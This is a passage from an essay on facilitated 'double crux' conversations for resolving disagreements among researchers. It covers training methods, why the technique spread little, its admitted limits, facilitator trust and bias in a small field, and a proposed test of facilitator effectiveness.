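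Tyre's training sessions are mostly exercises that turn small moves, such as paraphrasing or asking for a specific example, into habits. Beginners start as facilitators because, as he explains in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, steering a conversation while examining their own beliefs is too much for them. A drawback may be that trainees don't yet know how it feels to have a stranger ask what would change their minds.

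For practice between sessions, Tyre recommends Internal Double Crux, a CFAR technique in which a person who is torn about something argues both sides in their head. He advises taking every move that works in one method and trying it in the other, even when this seems silly. People can practise alone as often as they like, but their only feedback is their own sense of how it went.

Tyre is highly sceptical that anyone can teach most of the important skills except in person and more or less one to one. He ran small training sessions by video and recorded one as a test, but so much needed fixing that he didn't expect to publish it. A reader had suggested recordings because learners could watch several lessons and teachers could study their own technique. Recordings of real disagreements would be more useful still, but the parties would have to give up their privacy.

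Another possibility is to find out what Tyre notices. When researchers first asked the intensive care nurses how they recognised infections, the nurses couldn't say. So the researchers asked about particular babies, and from the answers they identified warning signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. One of the researchers and a new colleague later confirmed these signs with nurses at a second hospital and built a training programme around them. Somebody could interview Tyre in the same way about particular moments when he interrupted, or decided not to. The results would be harder to confirm, because there is no test for a misunderstanding like the blood test for an infection.

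### Why double crux did not spread

Raymond Arnold, a regular writer on LessWrong, asked in *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* why so few people outside CFAR's immediate circle had taken up Double Crux by 2017. People seemed to learn it by word of mouth, which suggested to him that it was hard to explain or that nobody had yet explained it well.

He also thought people lacked suitable disagreements to practise on. At local meetups, people often already agreed, or found as soon as they started talking that neither held a strong opinion. When they did disagree, it was often about deep moral intuitions, and they couldn't get far in an evening. People disagreed plenty on the internet, but they didn't trust strangers to argue in good faith.

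Arnold's main explanation was the number of skills involved. He listed more than two dozen, including noticing that you are angry, letting the other person change their mind without losing face, and working out what else should change when one of your beliefs does. Both people need these skills, and each has to trust that the other has them. Suppose a conversation needs eight skills and each person has a 90 per cent chance of having each one. The chance that both have all eight is 19 per cent (0.9¹⁶). If a facilitator reliably supplies five of the eight for both people, the chance rises to 53 per cent (0.9⁶). This is a good argument for training a few specialists, as Tyre prefers, rather than teaching everybody a simple tool.

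Several people replied that they had never seen the method work. One had twice tried it on a practical question and ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare, although both participants were utilitarians. He asked for a full record of a successful conversation. Someone who had watched Constantin and Salvatier said they understood the process mostly from watching, and little from written explanations. Another spectator noticed that the two addressed each other's concerns and never the audience's, so they could have changed each other's minds without addressing anything that mattered to him. Even a published transcript might therefore persuade few readers.

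A harder dispute was over what it shows when double crux fails. One critic thought the technique solved a problem that almost never arises, since most disagreements can either be settled easily by looking up the answer or are too deep for it. A defender replied that many of the roughly 1,000 people who had been through CFAR's workshops found it useful. He suggested that before dismissing it, the critic should take the class, get help from someone skilled, and try the steps on five different disagreements. The critic answered that homeopathy also has thousands of satisfied users, and that in 2014 CFAR had promised better evidence than personal impressions.

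Both have a point. It would be unfair to judge the method by people who have barely been trained in it. But if every failure is blamed on too little training, no failure can count against the method. The defender could avoid this by saying in advance how much training should be enough and how often people with that training should succeed.

### Limits that practitioners admit

Tyre has no method for psychological blind spots, which also makes the skill harder to learn. If a participant can't see what they are avoiding, they can't tell the facilitator afterwards whether she found it. The facilitator may also have blind spots, and if a participant points one out, she may think they are being defensive.

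Groups are also harder to facilitate than pairs. The facilitator has one relationship to follow between two people but 15 among six, which is about the most people Tyre thinks double crux can coordinate. Any of those 15 pairs may be talking past each other. Tyre also lacks practice with committees, so he has had less chance to find out what works with them.

He also concedes that a more active facilitator can do more good and more harm. If a good interruption saves twenty minutes and a bad one wastes ten, interrupting saves time on average only if the facilitator is right more than a third of the time. Beginners don't know how often they are right. They can avoid doing harm by staying quiet, but then they get little practice at the part of the job where skill matters most.

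### Trust in a small field

Evan Hubinger advised that people must be able to trust the facilitator, which is hard when everyone knows everyone else. A facilitator who understands alignment well enough to translate between two researchers has probably worked with, or taken money from, somebody close to one of them. Tyre began by helping people around MIRI and CFAR, so a critic of MIRI might reasonably wonder how he would handle a dispute with someone who works there. An outsider would have fewer ties but might not follow the argument.

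The facilitator also hears things that could do damage. A well-known researcher might admit in private that she doubts her own programme, and a month later the same facilitator might be helping her funder with a different dispute. Salamon vouches for Tyre's ability to keep such things to himself when he has said he will. People who know neither of them can't check this independently, because the conversations that would show it are confidential.

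A facilitator can also favour one side without meaning to. Someone who has heard one view at lunch for five years will describe it better than a view she first heard last week. Professionals in other fields don't always treat both sides alike either. The Jury Expert describes mediators who put pressure on both plaintiffs and defendants who hoped for a lot, but more on the plaintiffs.

Some precautions against bias take little effort. There could be two facilitators, one chosen by each researcher, which fits Tyre's willingness to bring in a second person. If both researchers agree to a recording that only the people in the room may hear, they can count how often the facilitator interrupted each of them and how often each rejected her restatements. Unequal numbers wouldn't prove bias, since one person may have been less clear, but they would give everyone something specific to discuss.

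### A practical test

Goldberg and colleagues suggest exercises for therapists such as rehearsing difficult conversations and practising on simulated patients. Facilitators could similarly practise on two volunteers who have each learned a position in detail, including a crux that they reveal only if somebody asks the right kind of question. Ten facilitators could take the same case, and the person who wrote it would know which of them had found the crux. Nothing would be confidential, so trainees could watch the recordings. However, the volunteers would have no career at stake and wouldn't become defensive the way Mara did about her failed experiment.

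With real disagreements, a facilitator could measure how well each researcher can explain the other's view before and after the session.

1. Before they meet, each researcher writes a page explaining the other's view, and predicts the other's answers to five questions they have never discussed. Each also writes down their own answers.
2. After the session, they write another page and repeat the exercise with five new questions.
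3. Somebody removes the dates, shuffles the pages and adds one by an outsider who has only read the published papers. Each researcher then marks the pages about their own view out of 10.
4. The facilitator writes down the marks she expects before she sees them.

The outsider's page helps to catch a generous marker. If it gets 8 out of 10, an 8 for the other researcher means little. The predictions are a second check, because anyone can compare them with answers written beforehand, however friendly the two researchers have become. The facilitator would know by that evening whether the session had gone as well as she thought, which is much closer to the feedback that Kahneman and Klein describe.

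To find out how much of the gain was due to the facilitator, some pairs, chosen at random, would have to talk for the same length of time without one. If the average mark rises from 3 to 7 with a facilitator and from 3 to 5 without, the facilitator has added 2 of the 4 points. If the standard deviation of the gains is also 2 points, about 17 pairs in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That makes 34 conversations, compared with 400 for a test that counts only dramatic successes.

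A facilitator who knew about the test might spend the last half-hour rehearsing summaries, and a researcher could score a 9 for explaining a view they still found absurd. Asking each researcher for a third page three months later, without warning, would at least show how much they had retained.
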